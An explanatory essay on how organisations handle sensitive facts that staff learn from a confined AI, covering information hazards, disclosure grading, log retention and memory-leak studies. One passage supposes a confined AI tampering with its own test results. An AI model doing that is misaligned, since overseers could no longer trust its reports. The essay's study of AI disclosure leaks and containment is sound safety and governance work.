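# When people learn sensitive facts from a confined AI: retention, disclosure and misunderstanding

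## Why confining an AI does not confine what people learn from it

An organisation may run a powerful AI system on machines with no connection to the outside world and let only a small group work with it. This arrangement, called a confined setting, limits what the AI can reach and who can reach the AI. It does much less to contain what the group learns, because people go home remembering what they read on the screen. Some of what they remember will be sensitive, meaning that it is true and could cause harm if it spread, and confining the AI does not settle how to handle that knowledge.

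Suppose an engineer asks a confined AI to review a software library that phones, banks and hospitals use to open compressed files. The AI reports a previously unknown flaw that would let a stranger take control of any machine running the library. The engineer confirms the finding, passes the report to a manager and goes home. Nobody has broken a rule, the AI is still on its isolated machines and no file has left the building, but the engineer has left knowing about the flaw.

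The case is close to current practice. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a new model look for unknown flaws in real software. The testers put each program in a container, a software environment cut off from the internet and other systems. They gave the model a paragraph that amounted to a request for a security vulnerability and left it to work. Some of the company's engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model to look overnight for flaws that let an outsider run programs on someone else's machine. By morning, they had a complete, working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in). When the company published its account in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Getting flaws fixed carefully also means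 that more people learn about them, because Anthropic sends the most serious reports to professional reviewers for checking before they go to the software's maintainers.

### Two copies of one fact

After that night, information about the flaw is stored in both the AI and the engineer's memory. The two copies are much the same, but almost no method of containing one works on the other.

The organisation can restrict who may log in to the AI, delete the record of the conversation or switch the system off, but it can only instruct the engineer, bind them by contract and trust them. The engineer understands that the flaw is dangerous and will probably forget the finer details within a year. The AI's copy may not fade at all, depending on whether it is in a log, a stored memory or the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves). The AI may also give the details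 to the next person who asks about the library, and that person may not know they are sensitive. An organisation deals with only half the problem if it gets a signed promise from the engineer but leaves forty colleagues free to ask the AI the same question, or if it wipes the conversation but never speaks to the engineer.

The engineer is an insider, meaning anyone who has learned a sensitive fact inside the confined setting, including contractors, partners and outside evaluators. Disclosure happens when such a fact passes to someone not cleared to have it, whether or not anyone says it. For example, if the engineer removes the library from the family computer, a spouse who notices has learned that there is some reason to remove it.

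Wiping the conversation may also achieve less than it seems. A model that found the flaw by reading the library's code can often find it again the same way, even with no record of the first time. Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of their model in parallel and told each to concentrate on a different file, so that they would be less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. Rediscovery can still be expensive. The most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, came from a thousand runs that cost nearly $20,000 in total, although the run that found it cost less than $50. So the AI's "copy" is sometimes a stored record and sometimes only an ability to work the information out again, given enough attempts.

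People outside the organisation can make those attempts too, with models of their own. In April 2026, Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a mailing list for security specialists, that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, were getting reports of the same flaw from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, concluded that people should assume a language model will give a similar result to anyone who asks a similar question, and should treat what it finds as already public. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation then made this a rule for anyone who used AI to identify a bug, because several researchers keep finding such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called them "pretty much by definition not secret", in a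 message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote that the maintainers of several DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seem to agree.

How far this applies to a confined AI depends on how much better it is than the AIs available outside. The kernel developers' experience involves public code and mostly tools that many people can use. A confined model may be much more capable than those tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser to turn into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These are Anthropic's figures for its own models, and they measure building exploits, a different skill from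 finding flaws. Still, a gap that large suggests that the engineer could for a while be one of very few people able to find out what they know. Anthropic similarly justified the model's limited release as a head start for defenders before comparable models become widely available. The engineer's silence matters most during that interval and less as other models catch up.

Research on containment has dealt mainly with what an AI may learn and do, and much less with what its users later say. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) classes information as sensitive when developers should keep it from the AI or when the AI could misuse it. *Thinking inside the box* examines ways of controlling an AI that only answers questions.

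### What the AI produced, what it is or did, and how it is built

Besides the flaw itself, the engineer knows that this AI can find such a flaw overnight without an expert's help, and probably knows something about how the employer got it to do so. A confined setting produces all three kinds of sensitive fact, and they differ in who could get hurt, how long the danger lasts and who has a fair claim to hear about them.

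The AI's results may include a flaw it found in a program, a design for a device or a molecule, or a mathematical proof. The harm comes from somebody using them. A software flaw is of little use to an attacker once maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it, but the design of a weapon can stay dangerous indefinitely. Most proofs could harm nobody, but a proof that a common encryption method has a shortcut would endanger whatever that method protects, possibly for years, while everyone moved to another. The engineer's case is therefore an easy one, and not all of its lessons apply elsewhere. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites a 2020 warning by Shevlane and Dafoe that AI research should not adopt the disclosure customs of software security wholesale, because whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends on the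 structure of the particular field.

Facts about the AI itself include its capabilities and any incidents in which it behaved badly. The Firefox results are one example. Anthropic published them but withheld the details of nearly all the flaws, which shows that an organisation can publish one kind of fact from an experiment and withhold the other. A report that a confined AI had tampered with its own test results would be another example of a fact about the AI. Outsiders have their strongest claim to these facts, because customers, regulators and the public all bear some of the risk that the system creates. But the facts can also embarrass the organisation, which gives it a reason to withhold them that has little to do with safety.

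Information about how the AI is built includes its training data and methods, and the software that surrounds the model and lets it act. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that evaluators who can see training data can better infer what dangerous things a model may have learned, but that showing it to them raises risks to security and to the developer's intellectual property. Those are separate reasons for secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same distinction between material that could make misuse easier and material that a company wants to keep from its competitors. A training method could be both, but a supplier's price list is only a trade secret, even if the company guards it closely.

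A single remark can reveal one kind of sensitive fact while keeping others secret. If the engineer tells a friend only that "it found something serious while I was asleep", the friend doesn't learn what the flaw is but does learn that the AI can find serious problems unsupervised. An engineer who was told only to keep the flaw secret might honestly believe they had followed their instructions.

### Information hazards

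The danger of letting such facts out is usually called an information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because potential spread is enough, the flaw became a hazard when the AI produced the report, before the engineer could tell anyone.

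A few of the types of hazard Bostrom lists fit the engineer's situation well. A data hazard comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, and the engineer's exploit code is another. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or even just the news that something is possible, because a capable person can work out the rest. The engineer's remark to the friend is a small idea hazard, since a rival laboratory that hears of it learns that the goal is achievable.

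An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through an enormous number of possible ways to do harm, and that anyone who points to a promising one shortens the search. If the library is open source, its code has been on the internet all along, including the flaw, but the attacker had no reason to look there. An engineer who mentions only the library's name gives the attacker that reason.

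The Linux rule divides a flaw in roughly this way. A reporter who used AI should discuss the bug in public, despite some attention hazard, but should not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers it. They may say that a reproducer exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately. So even when an organisation has to treat a fact as public, part of it may still be worth withholding.

Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to hide it. Bostrom catalogues the harms that information can cause but does not weigh them against its benefits. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

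### Mistaken understanding

Bostrom also leaves the harm done by false information out of his paper, because he considers many of the ways it happens obvious. They are less obvious around a confined AI, because secrecy itself can produce false beliefs. A mistaken understanding is a false belief that someone holds because others withheld the facts, released part of them, garbled them in retelling or interpreted them wrongly. It is the opposite error to disclosure, and measures to prevent either one can cause the other.

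Suppose the engineer's employer decides to keep the flaw secret. The library's maintainers get a private report, write a fix and, at the employer's request, describe the new version as routine maintenance. A hospital administrator reads the description, sees nothing urgent and puts the update off until the summer. The secrecy has led the administrator to believe, falsely, that the hospital's machines are safe to leave as they are. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

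Suppose instead that the engineer, worried about a sister who works at that hospital, tells her to stop using the library and says that the reason is confidential. Everything the engineer tells her is true, but she knows where the engineer works and fills the gap with what she has read about AI. By the weekend, her colleagues have heard that an AI has broken into hospital systems. In a draft of *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2009) describes a similar category, ideological hazard, in which a person goes wrong because a piece of information combines with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge that they already have. In the published version, he suggests that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more information.

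But the employer is trying not to give more information. To put down the rumour, it would have to say that there was no break-in, only a fault in how one library reads one type of file. That statement would be accurate and calming, but an attacker would learn from it where to look. Flatly refusing to comment is also risky. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

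The same dilemma arises in real cases. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the names and details of unfixed flaws makes some of their claims difficult to verify. A reader who can't check them might dismiss the announcement as marketing or conclude that no computer is safe, with little basis for choosing between the two. Withholding can also mislead specialists. *Autonomous Research Agents* relays an argument by Charnock and colleagues that tight limits on outside evaluators produce more false negatives, in which an evaluator looks for a dangerous capability that is present and misses it. A false negative is worse than an acknowledged gap in the findings because people will act on it.

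*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on modelling AI risks recognised both errors. Disclosure can improve preparedness and accountability, but too much detail can help someone misuse what they read. Participants also noted that, without some legal protection for those who report a problem, the people who know about it may have strong reasons to suppress it, even when disclosure would help everyone else prepare. The engineer's employer is in that position, since it decides whether the public hears about the flaw and may have the most to lose if the public finds out.

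## Deciding which facts are sensitive before anyone is told

The engineer's employer began thinking about the flaw only after the engineer had gone home knowing about it. The employer could have decided much of how to handle it before the overnight run started. Anyone who asks an AI to look for security vulnerabilities knows roughly what it may find, so an organisation can give each kind of finding a provisional grade in advance that sets who may know about it. Otherwise the first person to read the results grades them alone, early in the morning, while pleased with the discovery.

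Five questions cover most of what a grader needs to ask:

1. What could someone do with the fact?
2. How much does it add to what is already public?
3. Does the mere news that it exists give away the important part?
4. Does it help defenders more than attackers?
5. How soon will it lose its force?

Embarrassing facts and trade secrets belong under a heading other than "sensitive". Staff who see that word on a price list will take it less seriously when they see it on an exploit.

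### Who could use the fact, and what they know already

Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines when publishing research does more to prevent misuse than to assist it. An attacker gains from a finding only if they can understand and apply it but would not have worked it out alone. People in this "Goldilocks zone" therefore gain the most.

An intelligence agency may already have found the flaw in the compression library, and most people could do nothing with a written description of it. But people with hardly any skill can run working exploit code. A grader should therefore treat the library's name, the description of the flaw and the exploit as separate facts, even though they arrive in one report. Capable AI models have probably widened the range of sensitive facts since 2020. Anthropic's overnight exploits suggest that an unskilled attacker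 with such a model can now do more with a bare description.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging how sensitive a finding is by the most capable adversary. A state may be able to reproduce the finding without help, but many people with less talent and computing power cannot.

It is hard to judge how sensitive a fact is by comparing it with what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe think publication matters less if attackers would probably discover the same thing themselves. But they exclude two common arguments, that another group will soon publish the result anyway and that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, because nearly every group could say the same about its own work. They want researchers to ask instead what decision the whole field should make. The same problem arises with a confined AI, which may produce a hundred answers in a night, each a small step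 beyond a textbook. A person who collected them all might have something that no textbook contains.

The existence of a fact is sometimes more sensitive than its details. Conjecture, an AI safety company, presumes it is hazardous for outsiders to learn that its staff have used, or are even interested in using, a published technique to train networks faster. Anyone can read about the technique, but Conjecture doesn't want to draw attention to it. So a grader has to decide separately who may know what a fact is and who may know that it exists.

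A grade also needs a review date. Conjecture points out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, so estimating how long a fact will stay dangerous also helps an organisation judge whether it can realistically keep the fact contained. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 article in *Science*, proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data and having governments reassess the restrictions regularly.

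### Why software flaws favour disclosure

Much of the debate about AI disclosure borrows from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the vendor and later publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think this custom often makes sense for software. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help, so keeping it secret protects people less than it seems to.

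The case for publishing weakens where those conditions fail. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so a finding that helped someone make one would give defenders little to work with. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to abandon the master-key system, which would have meant changing the locks by hand, one building at a time. The imbalance between attackers and defenders is even greater in nuclear engineering, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

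Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI research often resembles the locks more than the software, because people who misuse AI tend to exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People are used to recognising one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but people would have to let it monitor their calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. In some cases the most likely defenders are large technology companies, which may discover the research insight anyway and so gain less from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

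They consider only security, not what publication does for science and the economy. They also note that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. Their account of software is a little dated because it depends on maintainers keeping up with flaws, and the backlog from Mythos Preview suggests that they may not. While a flaw goes unfixed for months, the software's users are not much better off than the owners of those locks.

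### Conjecture's policy, step by step

An organisation also has to decide who grades the facts. Conjecture's published internal policy on information hazards covers only insights that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and explicitly excludes reputational problems. The policy would not cover the engineer's flaw, but the same procedure could handle it.

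Conjecture classifies its code repositories, its projects and, where possible, individual ideas as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know something secret. Private information may be shared within certain groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory. Staff may tell anyone about public information, though they should still use discretion. Conjecture keeps groups small partly because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and they behave independently, the chance that nobody leaks is only 21%.

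When a project begins, its leader meets the infohazard coordinator, a named person with access to every secret and private project. They discuss what information the project covers, what forms it already exists in, who knows about it and who should, then propose a secrecy level. If they choose secret or private, they write an access document that lists who knows and what those people may share more widely. They move any written material into a folder that only people on the list can open. Anyone may ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Projects that could conceivably advance AI capabilities start as secret by default.

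Making a project less secret takes wider agreement:

- **From secret to private**, every member of the project and the coordinator must agree.
- **From private to public**, every member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.
- **From private or public to secret**, the person proposing the change must persuade the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader. If the project was private, Conjecture tries to contact everyone who knows about it, tells them of the change and has them read the policy.

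Conjecture avoids moving public information back to private, because it assumes that anything it has shared is out for good.

It is unclear whether Conjecture still follows these rules. The published version has no expiry date or notice of withdrawal, but the company planned to review it every quarter, so staff may have a different version by now.

Under Conjecture's policy, one person can get a project made secret fairly easily, but publishing it needs everyone's consent. This is a reasonable precaution because leaks can't be undone, but it also means that projects will tend to be wrongly kept secret more often than wrongly published. Conjecture also gave little guidance on which projects deserve which level of secrecy, and promised to write more after some months of experience.

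*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, offers a more explicit method for biology. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, uses a five-point scale based on probability and impact, and a five-by-five grid to place research in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work can proceed freely, higher-risk work may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation stops the project. An independent body oversees the judgements, and reviews take place before, during and after the research.

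That timetable suits a confined AI because an organisation can grade the request before the run, the answer when it appears, and any summary before it leaves the room. The scores are still guesses about what strangers might do, and a grid can make them look more certain than they are. They may be most useful when two graders score the same fact differently and have to explain why.

### The protein-screening study

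A recent case in biology shows how long grading can take even when everyone is trying to be careful. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that freely available AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening software did not reliably detect them. The group, led from Microsoft, then helped develop patches that greatly improved detection. The work was done on computers, so it did not establish that the redesigned proteins would do any harm. Urbina and colleagues had reported a related problem in 2022, when they found that a drug-discovery system could be used to design toxic molecules.

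The protein group delayed public disclosure until the patches were in wide use. Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at Microsoft, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. Working out what to put in the paper took from 18 months to nearly two years. Some experts the group consulted said that nobody should ever share such information, and others said that nobody could build defences without it.

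Tessa Alexanian worked on the study as technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from biology. She said the group asked what someone might do with each piece of data and whether publishing it would change the risk at all, given that the design tools were already available. This let the group publish more.

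This comparison is also close to the reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe reject, since any one dataset may add little to the tools already in circulation. Their objection is strongest when many groups release similar material. The comparison still helps sort the parts of a single study if the grader would be content for every other laboratory to release the equivalent part.

The group withheld three sorts of material:

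- the redesigned sequences;
- those sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had caught;
- the code for the whole process.

Alexanian thought the sequences and the screening results together would help an attacker more than the sequences alone. A grader therefore has to consider what someone could do with several facts at once, even when each would deserve a lower grade on its own.

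A researcher who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS and gives their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. Alexanian said that most people with a relevant reason should be able to get access. IBBIS gives anyone it turns down a list of reasons and invites them to reply. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the arrangement allows for declassification when the risk subsides and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft also provided an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely.

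Like a software flaw, this case began with a private warning and a patch, but the resemblance is limited. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi observe in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the most commonly studied weaknesses in screening tools tend to occur in several tools at once. A public report about one company's software could therefore expose weaknesses in other companies' software. A consortium founded in 2024 now works on coordinating the response.

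The danger may also grow with time. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the patched tools worked well against current design methods, but they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as the methods improve. They again placed their data with IBBIS. Some of this material, unlike a patched software flaw, could need a higher grade in a few years than it does now.

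### Three facts, graded

Suppose the confined AI has now found the flaw in the compression library and designed a harmful protein. Its developers also know how often it succeeded on an unpublished test of turning known flaws into exploits. The table gives plausible first answers for each.

| Question | Software flaw | Protein design | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could someone do with it? | Take over machines that run the library | Cause serious harm, if the design works and they can make it | Little directly, though a rival might change its research plans |
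| How much does it add to what is public? | A lot, until someone else finds the flaw | Uncertain without a specialist's opinion | A lot, until the model's release |
| Does its existence give away the important part? | Partly, if the library's name gets out | Partly, because it suggests that such a design is possible | Almost entirely |
| Does it help defenders more? | Yes, if they can fix it quickly | Only the few who build safeguards | Yes, if they can use the warning to prepare |
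| How soon will it lose its force? | Once most users have installed a fix | Perhaps never | At release, or when rivals catch up |
| **Starting grade** | Named staff and the maintainers, then everyone after the fix | Named people only, with regular reviews and no planned release | A limited group that includes outsiders who must prepare, then everyone by release |

The employer can check whether outsiders could find the software flaw by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on the same library inside the confined setting. If that model finds the flaw, outsiders probably can too, and secrecy may give the maintainers only a few extra days. If it fails after many attempts, the employer has better grounds for keeping the flaw secret until the fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes.

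The employer's own staff may not be qualified to grade the protein design. An AI researcher may not know whether it resembles something in a textbook or would alarm a specialist, and nobody should make the protein to find out. Until a biosecurity expert has looked at the design, the organisation should assume that it works. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 prompts curated by experts, may help with calibration. It is designed to separate the tiny fraction of biological information that could contribute to a catastrophe from the vast amount that scientists need. Most of what a confined AI writes about proteins will belong to the larger group. Even if the design is dangerous, the organisation can tell the makers of screening software that their product has a gap, and show the design only to the people who need it to close the gap.

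The test score is the most awkward of the three because it has hardly any detail to remove. Even saying that the model "did very well" gives a rival most of what they would want to know. By analogy with Conjecture's examples, a high score might be hazardous because it would encourage others to build the same thing. But software maintainers and regulators could use the same score to prepare. The methods behind the score can stay secret for longer than the score.

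An employer can test its motives by asking whether it would treat a disappointing score as just as sensitive as a good one. If it would announce the good score but classify the bad one, its concern is probably commercial.

### How a wrong grade comes to light

Someone with different expertise is often the one who notices that information has been graded too low. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the protein group met Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, at a workshop in October 2023. He told them that they probably did not want to distribute their early paper. The group knew a great deal about proteins and AI, but it took someone who thought about threats for a living to see the paper as a problem.

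An organisation can test its grading on a small scale by giving a colleague who is already cleared for the secret only the material it has graded harmless, and asking how much of the rest someone could work out. If the colleague can reconstruct the flaw from a library name and a meeting agenda, at least one of those needs a higher grade.

Excessive secrecy tends to produce complaints. When the protein group submitted its paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the group had left out. Alexanian said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the published version restored a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint. Even the preprint had impressed readers who were used to papers on AI and biosecurity with little data. She thought those papers often lacked data because researchers feared creating information hazards. Readers had found the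 arguments in those papers less convincing, and the caution about details may have led some of them to underestimate the risk.

Other signs may also suggest that a restriction is unnecessary. If an access committee approves every request, the information may not need protection. Staff who routinely pass around restricted documents may be careless, or they may have no other way to do their jobs. If outsiders publish a restricted fact and no harm follows for a year, the organisation should reconsider similar facts, although a year without harm is weak evidence about a rare catastrophe.

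An organisation can still release a fact it has held back too long, but it cannot recall one it has let out, so it has good reason to start with a cautious grade and review it soon. The review matters because people can complain only about omissions they have noticed. The reviewers at *Science* could object because the authors had told them what was missing and why. A developer might similarly agree with an outside evaluator on which categories of detail a report will leave out. The hospital administrator, who had read only about routine maintenance, had no reason to ask for more.

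## What the AI keeps, and who can ask it again

Suppose the employer has now graded the flaw in the compression library, so that only the engineer, a manager and the library's maintainers may know about it. Forty colleagues who aren't on that list can still question the AI that found the flaw. What they can learn from it depends on where the fact is stored. It may be in the original conversation, in saved logs, in a memory that carries over between conversations, in notes that other AI systems can read, or in the weights.

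### The conversation and its logs

During a conversation, a language model works from the text in its context, which here consists of the engineer's request, the library's code and everything the model has written so far. Anyone who can open the conversation, perhaps through a shared account, can ask the model to explain the flaw in simpler words. The model keeps none of this text afterwards, and the next conversation starts with the same weights and an empty context.

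The software around the model usually saves a copy in a log, though. The AI can't repeat the fact from that log unless somebody connects the model to it. Logs matter mainly because people can read them, including administrators, security staff, lawyers and anyone who breaks in.

An organisation that runs an AI on its own machines decides how long to keep its logs, while one that uses a developer's service depends on the developer's terms. In 2026, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gave these periods, all of which the companies may extend when the law requires it:

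| Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat that the user saves | Until the user deletes it or a workspace policy removes it |
| ChatGPT chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days more |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| Claude consumer chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days more |
| Claude consumer chat that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
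| Claude consumer chat that automated systems flag as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety scores |
| Requests and answers through Anthropic's API, the channel for other companies' software | Up to 30 days, with some exceptions |

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete the files it produced, because ChatGPT can save them separately. A file in a shared project stays until someone deletes the file or the project, or a workspace policy removes it. If the engineer put the AI's report in a shared project and then deleted the chat, colleagues could still open the report.

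Anthropic also sets a minimum retention period for its most capable models, which are presumably the most likely to produce a sensitive fact. In November 2026, its *Covered Models* policy was to keep prompts and answers from the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 families for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one will work. Staff can't normally read the stored text, but a small set of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

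Many businesses have confidentiality duties that make such logs a problem. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will keep neither their prompts nor the answers after processing a request. It was also testing automated checks that look for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan, with zero retention for some customers until the new system is ready. OpenAI warns that certain API features may still store data even under zero retention.

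Under both plans, the customer still holds a log. A confined organisation faces the same trade-off. If it wipes its logs every night, an intruder will find no exploit reports in them, but the organisation can't tell which colleagues have been asking about the library. It could instead delete the text of the answers early and keep the record of who asked and when for longer.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

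A court can override a company's data retention period. After The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, US Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the order was meant to help determine whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

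OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and ordinary API use, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed.

In October 2025, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve data. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty as of 26 September but required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex reports that this requirement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that OpenAI would keep preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts. On 22 October, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal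 and security team could access the remaining data, and that it would not give the data to the newspaper or the court "at this time".

If an American deleted a ChatGPT conversation in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, a copy could still have been in storage that October. The same was true for an engineer who typed a sensitive fact into an ordinary account, and the engineer's employer could not have changed that.

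### Memory that carries over

Many assistants also have a long-term memory. After a conversation, the software saves some facts or a summary, and later it inserts whatever seems relevant into the context of a new conversation. Unlike a log, this is text that the AI will use. It can last indefinitely, and a summary may remain after the user deletes the original chat. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but OpenAI says it can still draw on existing ones unless the user turns personalisation off.

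Suppose the engineer's assistant has stored the fact that the team is dropping the compression library because of an unfixed flaw. A month later, the engineer asks it to write to a supplier about a change in file formats. The assistant has a good explanation for the change in its memory and may include it to be helpful.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models for this kind of mistake. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each. They gave a model all of one person's facts, then asked it to write a message for that person, such as a loan application or a negotiation with a landlord. The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. A financial adviser needs to know someone's income but not their blood pressure. The researchers generated each message five times and had another model judge what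 it revealed. Their violation rate is the share of facts that a model disclosed at least once in a message that should have left them out.

GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, at 15%, but included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. Qwen-3 32B included 58% of the necessary facts but had a violation rate of 69%. GPT-5 included 57% and had a violation rate of 25%.

These rates rise with use. When GPT-5 wrote a single message once, it wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts. The figure rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when GPT-5 generated every message five times. If an AI reveals a fact with probability *p* each time someone asks, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If forty colleagues each ask once and the chance per attempt is 2%, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them learns about the flaw. If an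 employer tests the AI three times and sees no leak, that is only weak evidence that the AI will keep the flaw confidential.

The models often judged the general subject correctly but got the details wrong. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also 14% of those it should have withheld. When instructed to protect privacy, it shared less of everything, including what the recipient needed. In one pair of otherwise similar Qwen models, the version that reasoned before answering disclosed less and was almost as useful.

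The benchmark's invented people and single messages are simpler than real work, and newer models may do better. GPT-5 also labelled what was appropriate to share, so the benchmark partly measures whether models, including GPT-5 itself, agree with GPT-5's labels. Mireshghallah and colleagues reduced this problem by prompting GPT-5 to answer as people with strong, moderate and weak concerns about privacy, and counting only the cases where all three agreed. Because these are the clearest cases, failures on them are harder to excuse.

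In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) examined what the memory controls in commercial AI products do. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika and posed as two invented people, each with about 83 personal details. They mentioned the details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember anything. Then they deleted the chat history, left the memory in place and checked what remained. ChatGPT had stored 81% of the details and Claude 31%, and the average across the five was 49%. Asking about particular details uncovered an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory pages that users can inspect. An employee who doesn't find a sensitive fact on those pages therefore can't conclude that the assistant no longer stores it.

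In another part of the study, Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the memory and waited 48 hours. When they asked directly, ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 27% of its responses, Copilot in 24%, Replika in 13% and Claude in under 1%. Gemini gave none, although it gave a few when asked less directly.

These figures suggest that an assistant can go on using a fact for some time after the user has tried to delete it. They don't show that anyone kept the data for good, because two days is much less than the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves for permanent deletion. The figures come from only two invented users on free accounts, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

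The same study included a small test of whether an assistant would pass on what it remembered while doing a task. Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that would send email by itself, put stored details into messages to an outside recipient in 32% of trials. Across the test, 71% of the details leaked at least once. The researchers used prompts that could provoke a leak, so leaks may be less common in ordinary correspondence.

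A developer can also accidentally make a model less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that additional training that looks harmless can weaken a model's judgement about what to share. In one example, a model trained to be helpful brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An organisation that adapts a model for its own staff should repeat its leak tests afterwards.

### Notes that agents share

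An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file store, and often keeps working notes. Agents working on the same project may all read and write the same notes. The agent that found the flaw might write that the others should avoid the compression library, and why.

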